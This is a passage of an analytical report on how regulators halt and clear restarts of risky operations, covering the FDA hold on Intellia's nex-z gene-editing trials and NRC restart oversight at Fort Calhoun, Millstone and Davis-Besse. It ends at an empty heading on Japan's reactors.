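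The FDA's argument for acting quickly is strong, but it mainly justifies imposing the hold before an appeal. It is a weaker reason for denying sponsors the right to a review of scientific disputes by someone independent of the agency once the trial has stopped.

### Intellia's two gene-editing trials

Intellia Therapeutics, an American gene-editing company, went through this procedure in 2025 and 2026. Its treatment, nexiguran ziclumeran or "nex-z", is a single infusion that uses CRISPR to disable the gene in the liver that produces the protein transthyretin. In ATTR amyloidosis, this protein can build up in the heart and nerves. A Phase 3 trial, MAGNITUDE, tested nex-z in patients whose hearts were affected. A smaller trial, MAGNITUDE-2, tested it in patients with a hereditary form of the disease that damages the nerves.

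In Intellia Therapeutics' *NTLA Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive John Leonard said that a man in his early eighties had received nex-z in the MAGNITUDE trial on September 30, 2025, and entered hospital with abdominal pain on October 24. Tests found high levels of transaminases, enzymes that leak from injured liver cells, and of bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver clears. The trial's rules required Intellia to stop dosing and screening patients at those levels. Intellia also stopped MAGNITUDE-2 as a precaution.

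The company paused both trials on October 27, according to Clinical Trials Arena, and the FDA told it verbally on October 29 that both were on hold. CBER's procedure lets staff impose a hold without first trying to resolve the matter if the sponsor has already stopped the trial for safety reasons and is investigating. The sponsor then cannot restart the trial on its own judgement.

The patient died on November 5. Fierce Biotech's *After patient death, FDA lifts hold on 1 of 2 late-stage trials* gave septic shock as the reported cause of death and said Intellia thought nex-z had probably caused the liver injury.

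Before the FDA's letter arrived, Intellia ordered extra blood tests for the weeks after dosing, looked for characteristics that might put some patients at greater risk, and consulted the trials' independent safety committees. Leonard still called the letter central to the way forward, because the company would learn from it what the FDA required.

### Measuring the risk

Intellia Therapeutics (2025) reported in November that fewer than 1 percent of the more than 650 patients enrolled in MAGNITUDE had shown "grade 4" transaminase levels, the most severe category short of death. One in three patients in the trial was due to receive a placebo, so if all the severe cases were in people who received nex-z, the rate among treated patients would be about 1.5 times as high. Leonard would not give the number of cases or say how many of them had received nex-z, because the trial was still blinded,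 meaning that patients and investigators were not supposed to know who had received the drug and who had received the placebo.

MAGNITUDE-2 had no grade 4 cases, but this was weak evidence that its patients were safer. It had enrolled 47 people and assigned half to a placebo, so only about 24 would have received nex-z. If the true risk were 1 percent, a group that size would still have roughly a four-in-five chance of having no cases.

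The hold could protect only people who had not yet received an infusion. AABB's *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Gene Therapy Trials Following Patient Hospitalization* (2025) reported Intellia's estimate that 450 patients had already received nex-z. Nex-z is given only once, so these patients could not stop taking it, and Intellia kept following them during the hold. The earlier grade 4 cases had appeared about three to five weeks after dosing, and by early November most of the treated patients had passed that point.

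### How the FDA released the trials

The FDA removed the hold on MAGNITUDE-2 first, after 90 days. Intellia Therapeutics (2026) said on January 27 that the agreed changes included closer monitoring of liver tests. The company had also raised the planned enrolment from about 50 patients to about 60, without saying why.

MAGNITUDE stayed on hold for another 34 days. Fierce Biotech suggested that it faced more scrutiny because its patients tended to be older and therefore at higher risk, and because so many had already joined. On March 2, Intellia Therapeutics (2026) announced that the FDA had released it too, and listed these measures for both trials:

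- closer monitoring of liver tests
- guidance on short-term steroid treatment if transaminases rise soon after dosing
- exclusion of patients with certain liver abnormalities

MAGNITUDE would also exclude people with recent cardiovascular instability or an ejection fraction below 25 percent. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, so a figure that low indicates a very weak heart.

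The trials did not resume as soon as the FDA allowed them to, because Intellia still had to deal with investigators, ethics committees and foreign regulators. In late February, a month after the FDA lifted the first hold, the company was still reactivating MAGNITUDE-2 sites around the world (Intellia Therapeutics, 2026).

The announced measures were meant to keep some vulnerable patients out of the trials, detect liver injury earlier and treat it sooner. None of them changed nex-z itself. For the 737 MAX, by contrast, the FAA had identified the design fault and required Boeing to remove it. In its announcements, Intellia did not identify a mechanism that explained the liver injuries or offer evidence that the new measures would have saved the patient who died.

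The FDA may still have been right to let the trials resume. A hold depends on whether the risk to participants is unreasonable, and a known risk of serious injury may be reasonable if the disease is often fatal and doctors watch patients closely. MAGNITUDE is also the study most likely to show how common the injury is and whether nex-z helps enough to justify it. The strength of the case for resuming depends on the evidence Intellia submitted, which the public has not seen.

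### What remained private

The regulation requires the FDA to send the sponsor a letter explaining a hold, but it does not require anyone to publish that letter, the sponsor's response or the decision to lift the hold. In 1987 the FDA stressed that it would protect trade secrets and confidential commercial and financial information even after terminating an application.

Outsiders learned about the hold on Intellia's trials mostly from Intellia. Even independent coverage of the hold's removal, such as Fierce Biotech's *FDA fully releases clinical hold on Intellia CRISPR gene therapy trials*, relied on the company's announcement for the new conditions. Intellia's announcements named the measures but omitted details needed to judge them, such as how often patients would have liver tests and which abnormalities would exclude a patient.

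Intellia's release announcements did not give the dates when the FDA's letter arrived or when the company sent its complete responses. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the 90 or 124 days Intellia spent preparing its case and how much the FDA spent reviewing it, or whether the FDA rejected an earlier response. Intellia mentioned the steroid guidance and liver exclusions only in March, so it is also unclear whether they were part of the January agreement on MAGNITUDE-2.

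The hold on nex-z raises the question of whether the same problem could affect lonvo-z, Intellia's other late-stage treatment. A nuclear inspector would call this an extent-of-condition question. The two treatments use the same fatty particles and messenger RNA but different guide RNA, the part that directs the editing tool to a particular gene. Leonard said the two were "absolutely distinct" and that patients' experience so far supported this. The lonvo-z trial had finished enrolling before the hold, and its schedule did not change. Nothing Intellia announced shows whether the FDA asked if lonvo-z was affected, or what answer it received.

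Secrecy may make a sponsor more willing to give the FDA unfinished analyses, since competitors will not see them. The FAA made a similar argument about Boeing's data. Sponsors must also tell the investigators running their trials about new safety findings, so some people outside the FDA learn more than the public does.

But a hold letter can contain safety lessons useful to other companies. Under CBER's procedure, reviewers should consider what they know about similar products when deciding on a hold, so the FDA can use one sponsor's experience to judge another's trial. A rival developing its own gene-editing treatment for the liver would have had to rely on Intellia's brief public list of precautions.

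## How the US nuclear regulator clears a troubled reactor to restart

The NRC publishes most of its correspondence about a troubled reactor, whereas the FDA does not have to publish the letter that halts a drug trial. Outsiders can therefore trace how the Fort Calhoun plant, 19 miles north of Omaha, Nebraska, went from a flood and a fire in 2011 to permission to restart in December 2013. The NRC handled the case under Chapter 0350 of its inspection manual and later added lessons from it to the chapter. The current edition is *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023).

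### Which plants come under Chapter 0350

NRC inspectors rate most of the problems they find by colour: green for very low risk, then white, yellow and red. The agency uses these ratings and performance data to place the plant in a column of a table called the Action Matrix, and each column brings stricter oversight than the last. A plant in Column 5, "unacceptable performance", goes under Chapter 0350. If a plant is in Column 4, the NRC considers every quarter whether to move it under Chapter 0350. It may also consider this after a serious event, when an owner shuts a plant to deal with poor performance, or when an order or confirmatory action letter is keeping a plant shut.

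The NRC's rules used to be narrower. *Oversight of Operating Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition with Performance Problems* (2001) applied only to plants that had poor ratings, were shut down, and were already subject to an order or letter.

The Regional Administrator, who heads one of the NRC's four regional offices, chooses between ordinary oversight and Chapter 0350 with the agreement of a senior official at headquarters. Ordinary oversight may be enough if the owner already understands the problems and has a suitable plan. Chapter 0350 is therefore mainly for plants where nobody yet knows how many repairs are needed.

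A technical fault that does not reflect badly on a plant's owner can also shut the plant for six months or more. The NRC's *Implementation of the Reactor Oversight Process at Reactor Facilities* (2025), known as Chapter 0375, covers those shutdowns, partly so that owners avoid the "negative connotations" of Chapter 0350.

### Who sits on the panel

A senior manager from the regional office usually chairs the panel, and a senior manager from headquarters is usually vice chair. The other members typically include several branch chiefs, the headquarters project manager for the plant and the senior resident inspector, who works at the site. To make a decision, the panel normally needs the chair or vice chair and at least three other members, one of them from headquarters.

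All of these people work for the NRC. The NRC notifies its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing group of experts, when a plant enters the process and when it may restart. The committee can ask for briefings but has no vote on the panel.

### Building the restart checklist

The owner proposes a list of problems to fix before restart, and the NRC draws up its own list independently. The panel then combines them into a restart checklist, which the Regional Administrator approves. An issue belongs on it if, for example:

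- its risk rating is white or higher
- it led to a cited violation of the plant's licence or NRC rules
- the owner can no longer keep the plant in line with its approved design
- managers failed to stop an earlier serious problem from recurring
- the owner needs a change to its licence before it can restart safely

The panel also considers safety allegations and adds to the checklist any that have merit and pose a significant risk. For each item, the checklist records who is responsible, how far the repair has progressed, and which inspection report supports closing it. A separate document explains why each item was included.

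The owner hires a third party to assess the plant's safety culture, and the panel reviews that assessment. The NRC may then do its own assessment, unless it has done one in roughly the previous nine months and little has changed since.

Inspectors must verify the owner's work before the NRC closes an item. They use the NRC's standard inspection procedures where they can and write special plans where those procedures are not enough. Inspectors normally say little about areas where they find nothing wrong, but here they may give more detail so that the NRC can defend its decision to close the item.

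The panel can let some repairs wait until after restart if it records why. This is sensible, since not every fault in an old plant makes it dangerous to run. But it also means that a plant with a completed checklist may still have faults the owner hasn't fixed.

### What a confirmatory action letter adds

The NRC's *Confirmatory Action Letter* (2012) for Fort Calhoun made six commitments by the plant's owner, Omaha Public Power District, a written condition for restart, three days after the Regional Administrator had confirmed them with the company by telephone. The company would not take the reactor beyond "hot shutdown", in which it is hot but not producing power, until the NRC finished reviewing the work.

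The letter had less legal force than an order. Under Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act, the company had to notify the NRC at once if it understood the commitments differently. It also had to tell the NRC when it had completed them, or if it could not. If the company broke a commitment, the NRC could issue an order if it found that the failure had removed reasonable assurance that the public was adequately protected. The NRC could still issue an order for other reasons and penalise the violations that had led to the letter.

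This arrangement suits cases where the owner agrees that it has a problem. The NRC gets a clear condition without having to impose one, and it can replace the letter with a broader one as inspectors learn more, as it did twice at Fort Calhoun.

### The flood, the fire and the older faults

Fort Calhoun shut down in April 2011 for routine refuelling. Inspectors had given it a yellow finding in 2010 over its ability to cope with a flood. In late May the Missouri River began to rise, and the company put up flood protection around the buildings housing safety equipment. According to Omaha Public Power District's *Integrated Report to Support Restart of Fort Calhoun Station* (2013), the company declared the lowest-level emergency notice on June 6, when it expected the river to reach 1,004 feet above sea level.

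The next day, an electrical breaker caught fire. The company had installed the replacement breaker about 18 months earlier, but poor alignment and hardened grease had raised the resistance at its connections, so they overheated. The plant had two separate sets of vital electrical equipment in case one failed. Conductive soot and smoke from the fire got past a barrier and tripped a breaker on the second set. The plant lost cooling to its pool of used fuel for about 90 minutes, although the NRC reported that the water warmed by only 3°F. The agency eventually gave the failure a red finding.

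Most of what followed concerned how the company ran the plant. The NRC (2011) announced the first confirmatory action letter in September, mainly to cover recovery from the flood. In December it moved Fort Calhoun to Chapter 0350 because the company still had much work to do to determine the extent of its problems.

The second letter, in June 2012, came with a restart checklist of about thirty entries under nine headings. It covered the flood and fire findings, a failed contact in the system that shuts the reactor down, security, and the company's programmes for finding faults, maintaining equipment and controlling design changes. In effect, the NRC wanted to know why the company had missed these problems and whether it had repaired them.

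The NRC (2013) added three items in February 2013. One covered the many times in a single year that the company had found a safety system that could have failed. The other two concerned faults inside the containment building, which surrounds the reactor. Plant workers had found that structures supporting equipment did not meet all their design requirements. More than 600 pipes carrying electrical cables also contained Teflon, which can degrade under the intense radiation of some accidents. Neither fault was related to the river or the breaker, and the company might not have found either if it had repaired only the flood and fire damage before restarting.

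### How inspectors closed an item

In the first half of 2013, a team of 20 inspectors and specialists from headquarters and all four regions examined the items that the company said were ready. They read procedures and records, watched staff at work and interviewed them. The team had to drop 36 percent of its planned work because many items were not fully ready for inspection, according to its report, the NRC's *Fort Calhoun* (2013).

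It closed five items: the third-party safety culture assessment, a review of how well the organisation worked, quality assurance, human performance, and a review of the company's licensing commitments. It refused to close several others. Its main concern was that in many cases staff were still not properly evaluating and resolving current problems, often because they lacked good records of how the plant was supposed to work.

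The team also made 30 new findings of very low risk. One was that a detector meant to warn of ice forming at the plant's river intake would not have done so, because it was measuring water at an unrepresentative temperature. The company had been slow to correct a similar problem the previous winter. Another finding was that, since the plant first operated, the company had never ensured that its cooling pumps could work at the lowest river level the design allowed for.

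None of the new findings was serious by itself, but together they gave the NRC good reason to doubt the company's own checks. If an owner cannot reliably find and fix minor faults, the NRC cannot rely on its judgment that the major ones have been fixed.

Exelon, which ran a fleet of nuclear plants, began advising Omaha Public Power District in January 2012 and that August signed a 20-year agreement to manage Fort Calhoun's daily operations. The district still owned the plant and held the licence, so it remained answerable to the NRC.

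### The decision to restart

The panel should hold meetings throughout the shutdown, generally every quarter, and a public meeting near the plant shortly before restart. In 2001 the public could usually only watch the NRC's meetings with the owner, but under the current chapter, staff should encourage people to take part. At Fort Calhoun, the last meeting before restart was in Omaha on November 21, 2013, when staff reported that more than 90 percent of the work was complete or nearly so.

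In October, the company had heated the plant to its normal temperature and pressure, without starting the reactor, to look for leaks while NRC inspectors watched. It sent its final report on December 2. The panel recommended restart on December 16, and Marc Dapas, the Regional Administrator, approved it the next day. He told the company that the NRC had spent more than 23,000 hours on inspections and evaluations and had reviewed more than 450 restart actions (NRC, 2013).

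Approval came quickly after the company filed its report because inspectors had been checking its work for many months. The NRC later confirmed that they had also accepted repairs to a fault missing from the original checklist, inadequate protection against debris thrown by a tornado. World Nuclear News' *Fort Calhoun restarts after extended outage* listed better flood protection among the plant's other improvements.

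Dapas attached conditions to the restart. Three extra inspectors joined the two resident inspectors to watch it around the clock, and the NRC issued a new confirmatory action letter for work the company would finish later.

### Returning to ordinary oversight

After a restart, the panel reviews the plant every quarter. Before it recommends a return to ordinary oversight, it should verify that the owner:

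- has an effective long-term improvement programme
- is finding and correcting faults adequately
- has run the plant safely, with performance generally improving
- has controls on the problems that brought the plant under Chapter 0350

The Regional Administrator then consults headquarters and decides. The NRC waits partly because it does not consider its count of unplanned shutdowns valid until the reactor has run for 2,400 hours within the previous four quarters, which typically takes two quarters after a restart.

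Fort Calhoun took much longer than the usual one or two quarters. At a June 2014 meeting, the staff were still updating the Commission, the agency's governing body, on the plant's progress (NRC, 2014). Fort Calhoun returned to ordinary oversight on March 30, 2015, more than 15 months after the restart decision.

Even then, some of the promised work was unfinished. According to the NRC's *Closure of Confirmatory Action Letter Commitments* (2017), eight commitments remained open in February 2016. For several of them, the company still had to evaluate the design margin of structures inside containment and resolve any deficiencies. Three years earlier, the NRC had put those structures on the checklist of issues to resolve before restart, so it evidently let the plant run without a complete solution.

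The company's board voted to close Fort Calhoun in June 2016, according to RadWaste Monitor's *OPPD Board Approves Fort Calhoun Closure* (2016). Once workers had permanently removed the fuel from the reactor, a failure of those structures could no longer cause a fuel accident, and the NRC closed the commitments. It kept only the remaining work that mattered for the used-fuel pool.

### Three Mile Island Unit 1 and the right to a hearing

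The NRC handled Three Mile Island Unit 1, in Pennsylvania, very differently. It kept the reactor shut for years after the accident at neighbouring Unit 2, and let it restart only after hearings before a licensing board, a Commission vote and litigation. A licensing board is a panel of NRC judges who are separate from the staff that inspects plants. People with a sufficient stake in the outcome can become parties to the case, present evidence, question witnesses and appeal.

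The staff-run route is probably faster, because the panel can close each item once it is ready and the Regional Administrator can approve a restart without a trial or a vote. But Fort Calhoun was shut for about 32 months, and much of that time was spent finding and repairing faults. A hearing held during that work might have added less delay than one begun afterward.

Both routes are fairly open. Under Chapter 0350, the public can read the checklist, the inspection reports and the reasons for restart, and can comment at meetings. In a hearing, opponents can also make the owner and the NRC's staff defend their reasoning under questioning, which public meetings don't require.

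The largest difference from the Three Mile Island restart is in the right to challenge a decision. Members of the public can petition the NRC to act against an owner, but under Chapter 0350 the panel reviewing the restart also reviews and answers those petitions, so a critic who thinks the panel has made a mistake must first persuade the panel. At Three Mile Island, critics could put their case to judges who had not inspected the plant, and then to the courts.

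Besides taking time, that protection may miss faults at a troubled plant that nobody has yet raised, because a hearing is good at settling disputes the parties already know about. Plant workers found the weak structures at Fort Calhoun, and inspectors found the faulty ice detector.

Under the current rules, if the Commission itself ordered a plant to shut, the plant may need the Commission's approval to restart. Staff should expect to brief the Commission, with the owner taking part, once after agreeing on a repair plan and again after the final readiness inspections. This puts the decision before people who did not run the review, but gives the plant's neighbours no right to question the evidence.

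## Independent proof before restart at Millstone and Davis-Besse

Before the NRC put an outside safety culture assessment on Fort Calhoun's restart checklist, it had judged the owners as well as the equipment at Millstone in Connecticut in the late 1990s and at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2003 and 2004. Both owners had overlooked serious faults for years, so the NRC wanted outside evidence that they could now find and correct them.

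### Why the NRC did not rely on Millstone's own checks

Between November 1995 and March 1996, Northeast Utilities shut Millstone's three reactors, one for refuelling and two because safety equipment did not meet requirements. The company and the NRC then found so many differences between the reactors and their approved designs that all three stayed shut.

Such differences matter because the calculations of what would happen in an accident assume that the plant matches its documents. In one of the NRC's many examples, workers at two of the reactors had installed instruments without removing plastic plugs meant only for shipping. In another, an undocumented change at Unit 2 had extended a drain line outdoors, where it froze and disabled both sets of equipment supplying cooling water.

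Northeast decided to restart Unit 3 first. In less than three weeks in the summer of 1996, its list of discrepancies at the unit grew from 881 to 1,187, and the number it planned to fix before restart from 378 to 597. The NRC did not think the company's own programme for this work was enough. Northeast had known since at least 1991 that its internal oversight was weak and had done nothing effective about it. The NRC's staff also acknowledged signs of weakness in their own oversight of Millstone.

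On August 14, 1996, the NRC ordered an Independent Corrective Action Verification Program for each Millstone reactor. Once Northeast had finished looking for problems, an outside team approved by the NRC would check a sample of systems. The team had to report its findings to the NRC and Northeast at the same time, so that Northeast could not soften them first. Northeast then had to state in writing whether it agreed with the findings and why. It consented to the order and promised not to start any reactor until the Commission itself approved.

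### Choosing the verifier

Northeast chose the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy to verify Unit 3. Members of the public objected that the firm earned much of its income from the nuclear industry, and that Northeast was both selecting and paying it. *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), by the NRC's senior staff official, describes how the staff tried to address these objections.

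They checked that the firm, its subsidiaries and its staff retirement and savings plans did not directly own stock or bonds in the plant's owners. They also interviewed each specialist about past work on Unit 3 and any financial interest in its owners, designer or reactor supplier. The firm could not take other work at Northeast's plants during the contract or seek any for 12 months afterwards. The NRC gave its final approval in August 1997, about two months after the firm started work.

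Sargent & Lundy also had a contract with the NRC to supply five design specialists to help with the agency's own inspections. In March 1997 the NRC answered questions about the contract from the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, which Connecticut had set up to advise on nuclear safety. The contract gave the firm a reason to protect its reputation with the NRC, but it also meant that the agency was judging the independence of one of its own contractors.

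During the review, the firm and the plant had to communicate mostly in writing, and the NRC monitored all their contacts except administrative ones. Members of the advisory council observed many of the meetings and calls. These rules slowed the work because reviewers often had to write again to explain what information they wanted. The firm posted its findings and the company's replies online so the public could follow the argument.

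### Checking 15 systems out of 88

Unit 3 had 88 systems that were important to safety or risk. Sargent & Lundy examined 15 of them in depth, including their design, later modifications, maintenance and testing. The NRC chose four, based mainly on risk. The other 11 made up two groups, which members of the public drew at random from a list of nine groups at a meeting of the advisory council. They did so on the evening of the day Northeast told the NRC that it had finished looking for problems, so the company could not have known during its search which groups to give extra care.

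The firm also checked the points where the 15 systems connected to 51 others. In a second, less detailed review, it tested whether the 22 systems needed in an accident would perform as the safety analysis assumed. A third review covered about 300 past plant changes and the procedures for making them. Altogether the firm spent about 160,000 hours on Unit 3, while Northeast's own programme took about 700,000.

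Even so, sampling 15 of the 88 systems left considerable room for error. If five systems had each contained a serious fault, a purely random sample would have missed all five nearly 40 percent of the time. The real chance of missing them was probably lower, because the NRC had chosen some systems for their risk and the other reviews covered more than those 15. But undiscovered faults were the main worry at Millstone. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had found that problems there and at two other plants often went undetected or uncorrected for long periods. It pointed out that a backup pump is of little use if it has also been broken for months.

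### How findings affected the scope

The NRC did not begin with a clear rule for when bad findings should lead to a wider review. After a finding by its Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, and complaints from the advisory council and the public, the staff defined four levels of significance. In January 1998, eight months after Sargent & Lundy started work, they explained how each level might affect the scope:

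| Level | Meaning | Findings by May 21, 1998 | Likely effect on the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system breaks its requirements and could not do its job | 0 | Add more systems |
| 2 | One of a system's redundant sets of equipment could not do its job | 0 | Look for similar faults in other systems |
| 3 | A system breaks its requirements but would still work | 18 | Widen the review if the company's corrections are ineffective |
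| 4 | Minor errors in calculations or documents | 580 | Widen the review only if an uncorrected trend casts doubt on the design |

Members of the public wanted automatic triggers. NRC staff replied that design reviews were too complex for that, which was a reasonable objection, since 18 small faults with one shared cause could be more worrying than 18 unrelated ones. But the firm had already been reporting findings for months when the staff published their guidance, so critics had some reason to fear that the NRC could fit the rule to the results.

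The NRC never formally expanded the review of Unit 3, but its inspectors prompted a similar check. They examined a system outside Sargent & Lundy's detailed sample and found that trapped air might stop pumps needed to inject water into the reactor. Northeast had missed this in its own search. The company later showed that the air would not have stopped the pumps, but it also spent eight weeks checking about 25 systems for similar problems. This led to 14 problem reports, 12 of which the company had to resolve before restart. Callan considered the check equivalent to a wider review. It did cover more systems, but Northeast's own staff did it, so it was less independent than adding systems to Sargent & Lundy's list would have been.

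A failed test also showed that a review of documents could not replace running the pumps or having engineers who were willing to question the manufacturer's limits. Northeast had placed a plate that restricted water flow next to a flexible pipe joint. When engineers ran the pumps, the joint's metal liner came loose and pieces broke off. Sargent & Lundy had not predicted the failure because it relied on Westinghouse's analysis of conditions after an accident, and the flow in the test was more than 20 percent higher than in that analysis. The plant's test engineers had noticed sideways vibration that the manufacturer's limits did not cover, and their questions led to the discovery.

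### Whether workers could raise concerns

A second order, the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (October 1996), dealt with Northeast's treatment of workers who reported safety problems. Company studies since 1991 had repeatedly found that managers tended to punish such workers rather than reward them. Over ten years, the NRC had received an average of 42 allegations a year about Millstone, which its reviewers took as a sign that the company's own reporting channels did not work. The NRC also thought the large number of faults now coming to light showed that some employees had been reluctant to report them.

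Northeast had to write a plan for handling concerns and preventing retaliation, then hire an outside organisation to oversee it. The organisation could not include anyone who had been directly involved in the activities it would oversee. If a worker brought it a safety concern, it had to encourage the worker to tell the company or, failing that, the NRC. If the worker would tell neither, the organisation had to pass the concern to the NRC while limiting who learned the worker's name.

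Under the order, the overseer would survey workers, audit investigations of alleged harassment, observe how managers handled concerns, and compare the findings with past practice. It would report to the NRC and the company at least quarterly. The oversight would last until Northeast's performance satisfied the NRC. This left the agency a great deal of discretion, since the order did not set a survey score or a maximum number of complaints. A fixed target would have been clearer, but managers could have met a limit on complaints by discouraging people from complaining.

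Little Harbor Consultants became the overseer. Northeast also borrowed managers from other utilities to help run the recovery. One of them, Marty Bowling, told Nuclear Engineering International that ineffective leadership was the root cause, but that replacing the leaders would not by itself repair the damage they had done.

By spring 1998, the NRC's own interviews and observations suggested that supervisors were encouraging workers to identify problems, and that workers were now reporting even fairly small ones. Little Harbor considered the company's system for correcting problems acceptable. In April, Callan (1998) advised the Commission in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* that progress on employee concerns was good enough to support restarting Unit 3.

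Less encouragingly, Northeast's managers had used the phrase "isolate cynics" in a document called "Focus 98". A local group, the Citizens Awareness Network, petitioned the NRC about it, and the Commission asked its staff to assess the document. At a plant with Millstone's history, management could easily have seen a worker with a valid safety concern as a cynic.

### The Commission's decisions on Units 3 and 2

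In May 1998 the Commission accepted the staff's view on employee concerns, but the NRC announced that Little Harbor had to continue its oversight until the Commission decided otherwise. *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998) records that the company, Sargent & Lundy, members of the public and the NRC's staff spoke at a public briefing on June 2. On June 15 the Commission transferred authority over the restart to the staff, who still had to confirm that Northeast had completed the remaining work. According to the NRC, inspectors planned to watch the control room around the clock during key stages.

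The Commission was less united about ending outside oversight of employee concerns. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) shows that in March 1999 four commissioners approved the staff's paper on closing the order that required it, while Chairman Shirley Ann Jackson disapproved the paper in part. Jackson had announced the first verification order in 1996.

Unit 2 had a different verifier, the engineering company Parsons. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999) records that Parsons, public interest groups and a local official briefed the Commission on April 14, 1999. The commissioners then voted in writing. On April 29 the NRC (1999) announced that restart could begin and that Northeast had satisfied the August 1996 order. Northeast had by then decided to retire Unit 1.

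The commissioners heard from critics at both briefings before deciding, but the critics did not have the right to question witnesses that parties had in the Three Mile Island hearings.

### Measuring safety culture at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, FirstEnergy discovered that a long-undetected leak of reactor coolant had corroded a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse. The company agreed not to restart the plant without NRC approval (Federal Register, 2004).

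Replacing or repairing the reactor lid would not explain why nobody had noticed the leak, so FirstEnergy commissioned separate studies of its engineers' abilities, its corporate management, its nuclear safety review board, and the failure of plant operators to keep the rest of the organisation focused on safety. The NRC reviewed these studies in its inspections of management and human performance. FirstEnergy's *Davis-Besse Return to Service Plan* (2003) had separate parts on management and human performance, the reactor lid, the containment building and testing.

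FirstEnergy used both its own judgements and those of outsiders as evidence on safety culture. Lew Myers, its chief operating officer, sent the NRC the company's procedure for deciding whether its equipment and organisation, including its safety culture, were ready for restart (Myers, 2003, *Submittal of Revision 6 of the Nuclear Operating Business Practice*). The ratings under this procedure therefore came from the people who wanted the plant running again. The company had also promised an independent evaluation. A consulting firm, Performance, Safety, and Health Associates, carried it out in February 2003 and reported the results in *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003). FirstEnergy also surveyed workers in March and November 2003 about whether they felt able to raise concerns.

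FirstEnergy carried out the second survey in early November and later that month asked for permission to restart. Near the end of an inspection of the plant's safety culture, the NRC received the detailed results, which showed that several key departments had answered some questions more negatively than in March. The inspectors still thought the company's efforts had improved the safety culture overall. But on February 27 the NRC (2004) told FirstEnergy that the agency could not close the relevant item on the restart checklist until it understood why the answers had become worse.

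*Supplement to the Integrated Report to Support Restart* (Myers, 2004) had by then reported additional work since the company's November request. On March 8, ten days after refusing to close the item, the NRC (2004) lifted the restriction on restart. Its inspectors explained their conclusion in a report dated March 31. They thought FirstEnergy's response should deal with the problems if the company carried it out and monitored it properly. The agency therefore seems to have accepted a credible plan rather than waiting for the departments' answers to improve.

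When the NRC allowed Davis-Besse to restart, it ordered outside assessments of operations, engineering, the correction of faults, and safety culture every year for five years. At Millstone, it had required the main outside review of equipment and design before restart, whereas at Davis-Besse it left much of the independent checking until afterwards. Checking after restart is a reasonable way to track a safety culture, which can deteriorate once the inspectors leave, but it gives no protection if the original judgement that the plant was ready is wrong and an accident happens in the first year.

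The NRC returned quickly. Between July 19 and August 12, 2004, it inspected what FirstEnergy had done about the November survey. The company surveyed workers again in October and then hired an independent team to lead discussions with employees about the results. It also had the assessors present the first yearly safety culture assessment directly to a cross-section of workers, so that they didn't have to rely on managers for the findings.

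### What a good survey score proves

A survey measures what workers are willing to write down, which may differ from what they would do if they found a leak. The problem is worst where workers fear retaliation, because they may also doubt that their answers are anonymous. A plant with a bad culture can therefore score better than it deserves.

Workers may also give more critical answers as they become less afraid, so a lower score need not mean that conditions have worsened. The NRC was right to ask for an explanation of the fall in the November results instead of treating it as either a failure or random variation. Looking at departments separately was also useful, since a plant-wide average could have hidden a serious problem among operators or engineers.

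Surveys are more convincing when they agree with evidence about behaviour. At Millstone, inspectors could see whether workers reported small faults and whether managers acted on them. The test engineers' questions about the vibrating pipe showed this sort of behaviour directly, whereas a survey records only what workers say about it. But inspectors are more likely to see good behaviour during a closely watched shutdown. The harder test is whether workers will report a fault when that would mean stopping a reactor that is earning money, which inspectors cannot observe before restart.

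### The verifier paid by the plant

The NRC's safeguards at Millstone mostly limited Sargent & Lundy's ties to Northeast, but they could not remove the firm's dependence on the nuclear industry. A firm that kept one client's reactor shut might worry about losing work from other clients, and a 12-month ban on work at Northeast's plants would not address that worry.

Some evidence suggests the firm was willing to criticise its client. It issued 974 reports of possible faults it considered valid, although 241 of them turned out not to be faults and Northeast had already found another 98. NRC inspectors saw no attempt by the firm's managers to suppress reports. But they questioned the significance reviewers gave to some findings, and made the firm reissue several it had dismissed as minor editorial errors.

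However, nearly all the confirmed findings were minor, and reporting a small arithmetic error costs a client relatively little. A Level 1 finding that delayed restart for months would have been a real test of the firm's independence, but there were none. In about 12,000 hours, the NRC's inspectors listed 28 violations that they considered equivalent to Level 3, compared with the firm's 18 findings in 160,000 hours. This difference shows why the regulator needed to repeat some of the work itself, but it does not show that the firm was lenient, because the inspectors could choose promising places to look and did not have to check every calculation.

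The NRC could instead have chosen the verifier and billed Northeast, which would have met the objection that the plant was selecting its own examiner. Skilled nuclear engineers with no ties to the industry would still have been hard to find, and the staff argued that they had to balance financial independence against expertise. That argument justifies using an industry firm better than it justifies letting the plant choose the firm.

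### Doubts about the regulator, and the later record

A regulator must also be willing to act on outside evidence about a plant. An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the agency had failed to use information it already had about Davis-Besse, according to EHS Today. An NRC spokesman admitted that the agency had needed to do "some strong soul-searching".

The advocacy group Public Citizen, in *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy’s License for Davis-Besse Reactor*, accused the NRC of agreeing to delay the plant's shutdown despite knowing that the reactor was highly susceptible to cracks and leaks. The group also cited a 2002 survey in which only 53 percent of NRC employees thought it was safe to speak up within the agency. The NRC was asking FirstEnergy for openness that many of its own staff doubted they had, though that does not make its judgement of the company wrong.

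The formal record after restart supports the NRC's decision to allow it. Nuclear Engineering International reported that by 2009 the NRC had reviewed 20 outside assessments of Davis-Besse, checked the assessors' credentials and concluded that FirstEnergy had met the conditions of the 2004 order. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the NRC was partly judging its own earlier decision.

In 1998, Sargent & Lundy concluded that Northeast's procedures would keep Millstone Unit 3 in line with its approved design. Years later, when Dominion owned the plant, the NRC issued another order over apparent violations there. World Nuclear News' *Dominion institutes corrective actions at Millstone* reported that Dominion had to check a sample of the changes it had made since 2002 under a programme that allows some changes without prior NRC approval. The 1998 conclusion may have been correct when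 the firm reached it, since both the owner and the plant had changed by the time of the new order. The Day's *NRC reaches settlement with Dominion over apparent violations at Millstone* reported that the new settlement again called for evaluation by independent outside experts.

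## Restarting Japan's reactors after Fukushima

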